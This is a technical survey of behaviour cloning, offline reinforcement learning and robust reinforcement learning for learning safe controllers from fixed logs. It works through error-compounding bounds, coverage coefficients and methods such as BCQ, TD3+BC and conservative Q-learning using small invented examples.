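# Learning safe control from fixed trajectory data: behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning and robust reinforcement learning

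## Learning a controller from recorded data alone

Learning control from fixed trajectory data means building a controller for a robot, a vehicle or a medical treatment from recordings of past operation, without practising on the real system. Three families of methods attempt this. Behaviour cloning (BC) uses supervised learning to map recorded situations to recorded actions. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) also uses a record of how well things went, and searches for the behaviour that would have performed best. Robust reinforcement learning (robust RL) allows for the real system differing from the recorded one, and looks for behaviour that still works in the worst case. A common rule of thumb is to choose among the three according to who made the recordings and on what system. Much of the debate in the field is about how far to trust that rule.

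### Why the controller cannot practise

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. A program tries actions, observes the results and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more reward. This works very well in Go or the video game Dota 2, where losing a game does no harm. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) contrasts those successes with robotic surgery, sepsis care and autonomous driving, where dependence on trial and error has made the method nearly useless. A driving policy trained this way would learn that a manoeuvre causes a high-speed collision only by trying it. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) cites such collisions, and states from which a machine cannot recover, as the reason not to train from scratch in the real world.

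Expense and risk are separate obstacles to collecting data. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists robotics, educational software and healthcare as fields where collecting data costs too much, and driving and healthcare as fields where it is too risky. Cheaper hardware would help with the cost but would not reduce risks such as giving a patient the wrong dose.

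Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, review ways to explore more safely and conclude that no method can avoid harm entirely without some prior knowledge of the environment. The simplest exploration strategies usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one, regardless of risk. More cautious methods train a second "reset" policy to return the machine to its starting state when it is close to failing, but the machine can fail before it has learned how or when to reset. A log of past operation, such as hospital records or hours of recorded human driving, is one source of prior knowledge and often the only one available.

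### States, actions, rewards and what a log contains

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some *state* s, such as the position of a car or the condition of a patient, and the controller picks an *action* a, such as a direction or a drug. The *transition probabilities* P(s′|s,a) give the chance of each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A *reward* r is a number that scores the step. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that control theorists call the environment the plant and the decision-maker the controller, and that they use costs instead of rewards.

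A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *horizon* H is the number of steps in an episode. When rewards are discounted and the episode has no fixed end, 1/(1−γ) takes the place of H. Murphy gives the example of γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second, which corresponds to looking about 20 steps, or two seconds, ahead.

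The *value function* Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It lets us compare actions with their later consequences taken into account. If we knew Q exactly for the best policy, control would only require taking the action with the highest Q in each state. But a log contains only what followed from the actions that were taken.

The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the data. It may be one skilled driver, an old controller, or a mixture of people of varying competence, and often nobody knows its exact form. The log is a set of trajectories cut into steps. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each step has six entries: the state, the action, the reward, a safety cost, the next state, and a flag that marks a true ending. The flag distinguishes a crash, after which no further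 reward is possible, from a recording that ran out of time but would otherwise have gone on. A method that confuses the two will misjudge the value of the steps leading up to them.

Many logs do not record rewards. Robot demonstrations typically consist of observations, actions and a description of the task, as in the account of behaviour cloning in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. They capture things that are hard to write down as a reward, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup, but offline RL cannot use them until someone supplies rewards.

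### A junction with three routes

A small invented example shows how the methods differ. A delivery robot at a junction must choose one of three routes. The ledge is short and gives a reward of 10 unless the robot slips, in which case the reward is 0. The long way always gives 7. The stairs give 10 if the robot climbs them, which it manages only 30% of the time.

The robot's designers have a log of 126 trips from one building, the *source environment*, and will run the learned policy in another, the *target environment*. The ledge is slicker in the target building, and the robot slips on it on 40% of trips instead of 5%. The long way and the stairs are the same in both buildings.

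| Route | Trips in the source log | Successful trips | Average pay in the log | True value in the source | True value in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 100 | 95 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Long way | 25 | 25 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Stairs | 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The designers see only the middle columns. The true values, included for the reader, are the pay multiplied by the chance of success. The stairs are the worst route in both buildings, but they have the highest average in the log because of one lucky trip. The ledge's average comes from a hundred trips and is accurate for the source building, but it overstates the ledge's value in the target building by more than half.

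The junction problem has one state and one decision, so H = 1. Such problems are called *bandits*, after the slot machine, and theorists use them to study missing data without the complication of long sequences. With only one decision, an error cannot lead to further errors, so the junction problem leaves out the main worry about cloning over longer tasks.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found that the literature uses "safe reinforcement learning" in four different senses: performing consistently under varied conditions, keeping within constraints, pursuing an objective that matches what people want, and accepting human intervention. This report compares methods on the first two, because every method needs a correct objective and an emergency stop.

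Consistent performance becomes a worst-case criterion. Instead of one set of transition probabilities there is a whole collection, the *uncertainty set*, and the score of a policy is its expected return under the least favourable member:

worst-case value of π = the minimum, over every P in the uncertainty set, of the expected return of π under P

A robust policy maximises worst-case performance over a set of environments that someone has to choose. If the set includes nothing like the target environment, the guarantee does not cover how the robot will perform there.

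The other sense of safety keeps reward and harm in separate accounts. In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) every step carries a safety cost c as well as a reward, and the aim, in the form given in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to

maximise the expected return, subject to: expected total cost ≤ κ

where κ is the *cost limit*. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate it with an electric car, whose total energy use on a trip has to stay below what the battery holds. Anyone with a real battery will notice that an *expected* cost is a weak thing to limit. A policy that incurs no cost on nine trips and a cost of 10 on the tenth has an average of 1 and satisfies κ = 1, although one trip in ten goes badly wrong. Stricter versions limit the probability that the total exceeds a threshold, or apply the limit at every single step. In *Monotone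 Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* the requirement is an expected cost of exactly zero. Since costs in that formulation are never negative, an average of zero leaves no room for violations on any trip that has a real chance of happening.

Return and cost both depend on the environment. Suppose a slip on the ledge counts as a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1 per trip. A policy of always taking the ledge has an expected cost of 0.05 in the source environment, which is within the limit, and 0.40 in the target environment, which is four times the limit. It is a separate and hard question whether a policy learned only from recorded data can be relied on to stay within such limits.

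### Policy shift and dynamics shift

Papers on this subject speak constantly of "distribution shift", and the phrase covers two different problems. The probability of a trajectory shows where they come from. Leaving rewards aside, it is a product:

p(trajectory) = p₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states. If the new policy replaces the behaviour policy, the π terms change, and the robot will take actions and reach states in different proportions from those in the log. This is called *policy shift*. Any method that tries to improve on its data will cause it, because improving means acting differently. At the junction, the behaviour policy took the ledge on 79% of trips, the long way on 20% and the stairs on just under 1%, so a policy of always taking the stairs would rely entirely on a single record.

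*Dynamics shift* is a change in the P terms, so the same action in the same state has different consequences. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the cleanest formal version, in which source and target share their states, actions, rewards and starting points and differ only in P. The junction example fits this version if we treat a slip as a transition into a "fallen" state. Arriving earns a reward of 10 in both buildings, and only the chance of arriving by the ledge has changed. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) creates such shifts deliberately by altering the body shape of simulated walking robots, restricting the range of some joints to imitate partial failure, changing the friction of contact, and shortening the fingers of a simulated hand. The source and target can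 also be the same machine at different times. In *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022), the historical data come from an environment that has since changed, as happens when a gearbox wears.

The distinction matters in practice because more data from the source can cure policy shift and cannot cure dynamics shift. Another thousand trips up the source stairs would settle what the stairs are worth. Another thousand along the source ledge would only confirm the 9.5. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the two mismatches as separate sources of error, and notes that the mismatch between environments does not arise in ordinary offline RL at all. (Papers on robust RL call the source the *nominal* environment or model.)

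The remaining factor in the product, p₀, can also change. A car that always started its recorded journeys in a depot may start on a hill when deployed. The mix of states is then different, even though the actions and the physics are the same.

### How well the data cover a good policy

Policy shift has a standard measure. Let μ(s,a) be the share of the data that consists of action a in state s, and let d*(s,a) be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that the optimal policy spends on the same pair. The *coverage* coefficient C* is the smallest constant for which

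d*(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C* for every state s and action a

Rashidinejad and colleagues introduced C* as single-policy concentrability in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). Data from the optimal policy have C* = 1. No dataset can have a lower value, because d* and μ each sum to one, so d* cannot be smaller than μ everywhere. C* grows as the actions the optimal policy takes most often become rarer in the log.

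Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that, when there is only one state, C* is one divided by the best action's share of the data. In the source building the best route is the ledge, so C* = 126/100 = 1.26, which means the log is nearly expert data. In the target the best route is the long way, so the same log has a coefficient of 126/25, or about 5. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a suitably cautious method on a one-state problem like this, the number of records sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C*.

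C* is useful because it requires little of the data. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez write that non-expert data should ideally include every state-action pair. Earlier theory required roughly that, and an equivalent coefficient at the junction, taken over all policies, would be 126 because of the single stairs trip. C* excludes the stairs because a good policy never goes there.

One cannot calculate C* exactly from a log, because it depends on the optimal policy, which is what one is trying to find (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the log contains no example of something the optimal policy does, C* is infinite and the data alone cannot reliably lead to that policy. C* can also exceed 1 when the demonstrator was perfect. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of starting states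 that change between recording and use. C* depends on how often actions appear in the data, not on whether their recorded consequences still hold. For example, the log covers the ledge better than any other route, but what it records there is misleading.

### The three-way rule and the case it leaves out

The rule of thumb, as Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez state it in their section on trajectory datasets, goes like this:

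- If an expert, human or algorithm, produced the data in the target environment, behaviour cloning may be enough.
- If a non-expert produced the data in the target environment, use offline RL, which looks for the best policy while avoiding actions outside the data.
- If the data come from a similar environment that is not the target, use robust RL, to allow for the unknown difference.

Meta-learning is another approach, which learns a general starting point from many variants of an environment, but it needs recordings from many of those variants. Someone with a single log is left with behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning and robust reinforcement learning.

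The rule is reasonable in terms of the two shifts. Cloning suits data with C* close to 1 and no dynamics shift, offline RL suits policy shift, and robust RL suits dynamics shift. But data can come from experts or non-experts, in the target environment or a different one, and the rule distinguishes experts from non-experts only in the target environment. It has no separate recommendation for expert data from a different environment. This situation is not unusual. For example, a company might record skilled drivers in one model of car and want a policy for next year's model.

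Under a literal reading of the rule, this company should use robust RL. But robust methods that learn from fixed datasets require known rewards, and *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) concludes that they can't be used with demonstrations alone. The problem with cloning is that if the dynamics differ, an expert's actions no longer lead to the same states. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) therefore discards the recorded actions and imitates only the sequence of states. Even this may fail, since some demonstrations are physically impossible for the new machine. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a filter by Cao and Sadigh that removes such demonstrations from the training data. It uses a model that takes two successive states and returns the action that would link them, or "None" if no action could. Learning an accurate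 model of this kind is itself difficult.

Researchers have recently begun to treat imitation learning under changed dynamics as a separate problem. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) aims to learn a policy that withstands such changes using only expert demonstrations from one environment. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adds recordings from the target environment that don't include expert actions, and lets the policy abstain as a safety mechanism.

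The junction shows why good demonstrations are not enough here. If an expert who knew the source building had made all 126 trips, every trip would have correctly followed the ledge. That log would have C* = 1 for the source, the best possible value, but C* would be infinite for the target because the log has no record of the long way.

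## The case for copying the expert

Behaviour cloning is attractive largely because it needs no reward function and no value estimates. Writing a reward function can be harder than doing the task, and an error in value estimates can make the stairs look like the best route after a single lucky trip up them. Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning, so engineers can use the same software and large networks that they use to classify images.

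*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) traces the idea of copying an expert back at least to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images by imitating a human driver. According to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), modern large-scale robot control relies mainly on behaviour cloning and other forms of imitation.

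### The objective and the policies that use it

Suppose the log holds n expert trajectories of H steps each, and let Π be the *policy class*, the set of policies that the chosen network can represent. Cloning selects

π̂ = the policy π in Π that maximises Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜⁱ | sₜⁱ)

where sₜⁱ and aₜⁱ are the state and action at step t of trajectory i. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and the same sum with its sign reversed is the *log loss*. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 at that step. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at zero it is infinite. Rewards and transition probabilities do not appear in the formula.

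If there are only a few possible actions, the network can output a probability for each. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, the simplest approach is to predict one action and penalise its squared distance from the recorded one. This works badly when experts differ. If half of them pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, which leads straight into the pillar.

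The most popular policy types today, diffusion and flow matching, avoid this averaging by turning random noise into an action. To train a flow-matching policy, one takes a recorded action a, draws a random vector z and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x = (1 − τ)z + τa

The network receives x, τ and the state s, and learns to predict the direction a − z, which points from the noise to the action. At run time the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps to reach an action. Different noise can lead to different actions, so some runs pass the pillar on the left and others on the right. Diffusion policies work similarly. Training adds noise to recorded actions in stages, and the network learns to remove it. Both methods minimise squared error in predicting noise or directions rather than log loss, so theorems about log loss do not apply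 to them directly.

Cloning has fewer parts to tune than methods that train a value function alongside the policy, but Park and Levine's experiments suggest that it needs more tuning than its supporters often claim. They built a simulated benchmark of 28 manipulation tasks, with scripted demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. Performance kept improving as networks grew to about half a billion parameters, even though the policies received exact state measurements rather than images. Multiplying the position coordinates by 10 or by 0.1 barely changed the training and validation losses but made a large difference to how well the robot did the task, even with an endless supply of new demonstrations.

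Validation loss was a poor guide in other ways too. Success rates generally held up or improved long after the loss on held-out data had started to rise, which is usually the sign to stop training. In one task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same distribution, and making the networks four times larger did not remove the effect. Park and Levine have no settled explanation. Anyone who cannot test policies on the real machine may therefore choose the worse of two clones by comparing their validation losses.

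### How a small error rate can become a large loss

Pomerleau had already noticed that a network shown only accurate driving does not learn how to recover from a mistake. Supervised learning assumes that the examples a model sees in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. A controller breaks this assumption because its own actions determine which states it sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting bound on *regret*, the expert's expected return minus the learner's, grows with the square of the horizon.

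Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let the expert be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. As long as the learner is still on the expert's path, it picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Its first mistake then comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case the learner never finds its way back and earns nothing from then on, which costs it up to H − t + 1. Adding up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

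regret ≤ Σₜ ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹(H − t + 1) ≤ min{H, εH²}

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the sum is about 4.9 out of a possible 100. With H = 1,000, it is about 368 out of a possible 1,000. Making the episode ten times longer makes the loss about 75 times larger, even though ε is the same.

In practice, the error rate varies from step to step. If it is εₜ at step t and averages ε over the episode, the same reasoning bounds the regret by Σₜ εₜ(H − t + 1), which is at most H × Σₜ εₜ = εH². The regret comes closest to εH² when the errors fall at the start, where each one can spoil the whole episode.

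This argument depends on the per-step reward. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to tasks that either succeed or fail at the end, such as picking up an object. A robot that drops the object early is penalised only once, at the end, so the bound falls to εH.

### An example that reaches the bound

Ross and Bagnell's example has three states, which we call the start, the road and the ditch. Every episode begins at the start and lasts H steps. Each state has two actions, and any action that differs from the expert's incurs a loss of 1. The expert's action at the start leads to the road, where the expert stays for the rest of the episode. The other action leads to the ditch, which the expert never visits.

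In slides on their paper, Brantley and colleagues describe a learner that takes the wrong action at the start with probability εH. It behaves perfectly on the road, but in the ditch it always chooses wrongly and stays there. The start accounts for only 1/H of the expert's recorded steps, so the learner's error rate on the expert's data is εH × 1/H = ε. Its errors in the ditch don't count towards this rate because the ditch is not in the data. But in a fraction εH of its episodes, the learner loses one point at each of the H steps, so its expected regret is εH². With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, it agrees with the expert on 99.9% of recorded steps, ends up in the ditch in one episode out of ten, and loses 10 points per episode on average.

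This shows that the bound is tight in the sense given by *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), which is that there is a decision process in which the ratio of regret to classification error reaches the order of H². But cloning would not necessarily produce such a learner. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning makes no errors on this example after a single expert trajectory. That trajectory reveals the right action at the start, and a learner that gets the start right never reaches the ditch.

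Brantley and colleagues measured high regret for cloning in some of their 500 simulated trials on the same three states. However, they drew their clone at random from the policies that remained plausible after the demonstrations. The maximum-likelihood policy would have followed the expert every time.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, with |S| states and N expert trajectories, any learning method has a regret of at least about |S|H²/N on some problem, even if it can practise in the environment and consult the expert as it goes. The hard problems contain states that the learner has never seen, where it has no information about what the expert would do or where any action leads. Cloning a deterministic expert achieves the same rate, so live access to the expert, which DAgger requires, does not improve the rate in the worst case. Exact knowledge of the transition probabilities lowers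 the dependence on the horizon from H² to at most H^1.5, but a log alone does not supply it.

### Counting bad trajectories instead of bad steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) changed how theorists see cloning by replying to the classical argument, which starts from an error rate per step. They start instead from the probability that a whole trajectory contains a mistake, and bound it directly in terms of the number of demonstrations.

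The argument is simplest when Π is a finite set of deterministic policies that includes the expert's. The expert's policy matches every recorded action, so the policy that cloning selects must too. For any policy, let q be the probability that it would disagree with the expert at least once along a new expert trajectory.

1. A policy whose q exceeds some number x agrees with the expert on all n independent trajectories with probability at most (1−x)ⁿ, which is no more than e⁻ⁿˣ.
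2. There are |Π| policies, so the probability that any policy with q above x passes this test is at most |Π|e⁻ⁿˣ. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for x shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy has q ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n.
3. Now let the clone and the expert run side by side with the same luck. They behave identically until they first disagree, so their returns can differ only in a fraction q of episodes. If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and R, the difference is at most R.

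Together these steps give

regret ≤ R × log(|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon H does not appear explicitly in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the regret is at most 0.018, whether the task takes a hundred steps or ten thousand. If the reward is dense, with up to 1 point available at every step, R can be as large as H and the bound is linear in H.

The two analyses are compatible. If a bad trajectory typically contains one departure from the expert's choices, as in the three-state example, then ε is about q/H and the classical bound, εH², is about qH, which matches the trajectory-level bound when R = H. If many of the disagreements fall on the same few trajectories, ε can be close to q, and the classical bound overstates the possible regret by a factor of up to H.

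Log loss matters when policies are random. A trajectory's probability is a product of policy terms and transition terms, and the transition terms are the same for every policy. Maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over individual steps therefore also maximises the probability of the complete recorded trajectories. A learner that gives each correct action a probability of 0.999 takes the correct action at all 1,000 steps of a trajectory only 37% of the time. Log loss adds up these small shortfalls, whereas measuring how often the most likely action is correct would miss them.

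Sharing parameters across time steps keeps log|Π| from growing with the horizon. A table with a separate rule for every step has H × |S| entries, so log|Π| is H|S| log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With dense rewards, the regret bound is then of order H²|S| log|A|/n. This bound grows quadratically with the horizon, in agreement with the limit that Rajaraman and colleagues proved. A neural network that applies the same weights at every step avoids this quadratic growth.

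When the expert is deterministic, the error bound falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. When the expert acts partly at random, Foster, Block and Misra's general bound falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√n.

The assumption that the policy class contains the expert is the most likely to fail. Human operators react to things the sensors did not record, and Park and Levine suspect that human demonstrations are strongly non-Markovian, meaning that an action depends on what the person was already doing as well as the present state. A policy of the form π(a|s) cannot match such a person exactly, however many demonstrations it learns from. This may be part of why robot policies often work better when they commit to several actions at a time.

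The theorem is also more useful for showing how regret depends on the horizon than for predicting how large regret will be in a given application. A network with a million 16-bit weights can represent up to 2 to the power of 16 million policies, a number whose natural logarithm is about 11 million. On this crude count, the bound would give no information without more than 11 million demonstrations. Finer measures of the network's capacity can lower that figure.

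Foster, Block and Misra tested that dependence in two standard environments: Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker with continuous joint control, and BeamRider, an Atari game with a small set of discrete actions. They trained clones with log loss on expert trajectories, varied the number of trajectories and the horizon, and measured the regret. In Walker2d regret did not depend on the horizon, and in BeamRider it fell slightly as the horizon grew, whereas quadratic growth would have been easy to see. But the experts in these tests were trained policies acting in simulators, and a neural network can imitate another network more closely than it can imitate a person. The Walker2d result also doesn't guarantee the same for continuous control in general, because theorists have since constructed continuous problems where cloning errors grow very fast.

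### Cloning at the junction

The junction involves only one decision, so the quality of the demonstrations determines how well a clone does in a given building. A clone of the expert who always takes the ledge earns 9.5 per trip in the source building and 6.0 in the target building.

The mixed log from the first section gives a different clone. With a single state, maximum likelihood simply reproduces the proportions in the data, so the robot takes the ledge with probability 100/126, the long way with probability 25/126 and the stairs with probability 1/126. Its expected reward in the source building is

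(100 × 9.5 + 25 × 7 + 1 × 3) / 126 ≈ 8.95

A cloned policy performs exactly as well as whoever made the recordings, and it copies their less successful habits too. In the target building, the same clone earns about 6.17, slightly more than the clone of the expert, because it still takes the longer route on a fifth of its trips.

### Copying only the best trajectories

If the log includes returns, *filtered cloning* is an easy way to do better than the average demonstrator. It keeps only the trajectories with high returns, such as those above a threshold or in the top tenth, and trains on them with the ordinary cloning objective, so it doesn't need a value function.

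Keeping only the trips that earned 10 leaves 95 by the ledge and one by the stairs. The filtered clone earns about 9.43 in the source building, close to the optimum of 9.5. In the target building it earns 5.97, less than the unfiltered clone, because the filter has removed every trip by the long way. Filtering favours the behaviour that earned the most where the trips were recorded, so it can discard behaviour needed in a changed environment.

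The filter also cannot distinguish skill from luck, so it keeps the one lucky trip up the stairs. If the log had contained 100 attempts at the stairs, about 30 would have succeeded and passed the filter, which would still have dropped all 25 trips by the dependable long way. Averaging the outcomes of every attempt at the same action would reveal the stairs' low success rate, but filtered cloning uses only the trips it keeps.

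Filtered cloning has a further limitation on longer tasks because it can only keep or discard each recorded trip as a whole. Suppose one trip begins well and ends badly, and another begins badly and ends well. A method must estimate the value of the states in between to determine that the good beginning leads to a state from which the good ending is possible.

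## The case for conservative offline reinforcement learning

Offline RL estimates the value of the states in a trip, so it can join the good beginning of one recorded trip to the good ending of another if both pass through the same state. Researchers call this *stitching*, and it lets a policy outperform every trip in the log.

The estimates used for stitching can be badly wrong for actions that appear rarely or never in the data. The methods below all guard against this with some form of *pessimism*, by avoiding those actions or lowering their estimated value.

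### Stitching in a small maze

Suppose a robot must get from a lobby to a charging dock, and the log contains two trips. One goes from the lobby through a hall into a storeroom, which is a dead end, and receives a reward of 0. The other goes from an office through the same hall to the dock and receives a reward of 10. No recorded trip goes from the lobby to the dock.

A clone of both trips walks from the lobby to the hall and then turns towards the dock half the time. Filtered cloning keeps only the trip that earned 10, so it has no example of what to do in the lobby. Q-learning, the standard way to learn values from individual steps, repeatedly applies the Bellman update:

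Q(s,a) ← r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The update sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is *bootstrapping*. With γ = 0.9, the two trips give

Q(hall, towards the dock) = 10
Q(hall, towards the storeroom) = 0
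Q(lobby, towards the hall) = 0 + 0.9 × max(10, 0) = 9

The resulting policy takes the robot from the lobby through the hall to the dock, a path that neither trip contains. Combining the trips this way relies on the Markov assumption that the hall is the same state wherever the robot came from. If robots from the office carried a key to the dock and the log did not record it, a robot following this path from the lobby would have no key and find the dock locked.

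### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed log

The hall has only two exits, and the log covers both. A real robot may choose from a continuous range of steering angles, and a neural network will output a value for every angle, including those not in the log. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the name *extrapolation error* to unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs that the data do not contain.

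Such errors inflate the value estimates even when they are as often too low as too high, because the Bellman update takes a maximum, which tends to pick out estimates that are too high. Suppose a state has ten untried actions, each truly worth 5, and the network's estimate for each is independently off by +2 or −2 with equal probability. The average error is zero, but the update uses 7 instead of 5 unless all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand times. With a discount factor of 0.9, bootstrapping passes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 of the excess back to the preceding state, where a new maximum adds another 2 and makes it 3.8. Over a long chain of states, the excess approaches 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

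Online learning corrects such mistakes because the robot tries the overrated action, receives less reward than predicted, and lowers its estimate. With a fixed log, no new data can correct the estimate, so the policy learns to prefer the action because of the error.

Errors occur even for actions that appear in the log, because a handful of recorded outcomes gives inaccurate transition probabilities. Training also weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the log, so a network can be accurate on average over the log but inaccurate in the states a new policy visits.

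Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, a standard method that trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions with high estimates. They trained it on three kinds of fixed data: a million varied steps from another DDPG agent's training, a million steps from an expert, and the growing record of an agent that was learning at the same time. In the last case, both agents learned from the same data, but the one that had not collected it performed worse in every trial. On the expert's data, the learner soon switched to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

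### Staying close to the recorded actions

The remedy of Fujimoto and colleagues, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts the maximum to actions that someone has tried. When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the update becomes

Q(s,a) ← r + γ × max of Q(s′,a′) over those a′ that the log contains in state s′

If the environment is deterministic and the log consists of complete trajectories, this update converges to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. That policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. In the maze, the policy takes the path worth 9.

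When an action's outcome is deterministic, a single record is enough to know where it leads. The outcome of taking the stairs at the junction is not deterministic, but taking the restricted maximum would still select them because of their one lucky climb.

For continuous actions, BCQ trains a generative model to propose n actions that resemble the recorded ones. Another network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ, and the policy takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0 this is essentially cloning, and with a very large n and Φ it becomes ordinary Q-learning. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and uses a weighted average of their estimates that favours the lower one. The estimates tend to differ where data are scarce, so the weighting lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar states.

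In the Hopper experiments and similar ones, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. One dataset came from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise, and BCQ did much better than that demonstrator.

BCQ needs four networks. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got competitive results by adding one term to TD3, an improved version of DDPG. Their method, TD3+BC, selects

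π = the policy that maximises the average over the log of [ λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

The first part favours actions with high estimated values. The second is a cloning penalty, the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded action a. Training is close to cloning when λ is small, and the value estimates dominate as λ grows. The right λ depends on the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. The only other change is to rescale each state feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. TD3+BC matched the leading methods of its time in less than half their computing time.

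The squared distance is also smallest at the average of the recorded actions, so the pillar causes the same problem as in simple cloning. Only the value estimates can then steer the policy to one side.

### Lowering the value of unsupported actions

Another approach leaves the policy free and corrects the values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-network to minimise

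α × { average over s of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) ] − average over (s,a) of Q(s,a) } + ½ × average of [ Q(s,a) − target ]²

where all three averages run over the log. The last term is the usual one, which fits Q to the Bellman target. The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, recorded or not, so minimising it pushes down whichever estimates are highest. The middle term has a minus sign and therefore pushes up the values of recorded actions. If a recorded action already has the highest value, the two pressures nearly cancel. If an untried action has the highest value, only the downward pressure applies to it. The number α sets the strength of the correction.

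The junction has one state and one decision, so we can solve for the minimum. Let μ(a) be the share of the log that took route a, and let π(a) be the probability of a under a policy that chooses in proportion to exp Q(a). Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = average reward of a − α × ( π(a)/μ(a) − 1 )

The stairs make up only 1/126 of the log, so any sizeable probability of choosing them produces a large ratio and a large penalty. With α = 1, the values settle at about 9.4 for the ledge, 7.4 for the long way and 6.3 for the stairs. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) therefore chooses the ledge, the right choice in the source building.

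The value for the long way is above its true value of 7.0, which the theory allows because CQL does not guarantee a lower bound for each action separately. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the *average* estimated value under the learned policy is at most the true one if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. At the junction, α = 1 is slightly too small. The lucky climb still inflates the estimate for the stairs, so the average is 9.09, while the policy's true value in the source building is 8.97. The α required for the guarantee shrinks as the number of records grows. Kumar and colleagues also bound, with high probability, how much worse the learned policy can perform than the behaviour policy, and this margin narrows with more data.

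The tests of CQL used D4RL, a widely used collection of fixed datasets for simulated control. In its AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must learn to reach a goal in a maze from recorded trips to other places, so success depends on stitching together parts of different trips. On a medium-sized maze, CQL scored 61.2, where 100 means reaching the goal every time, while several methods that constrain the policy scored 0. On a large maze, CQL scored only 15.8, but every earlier method tested scored 0.

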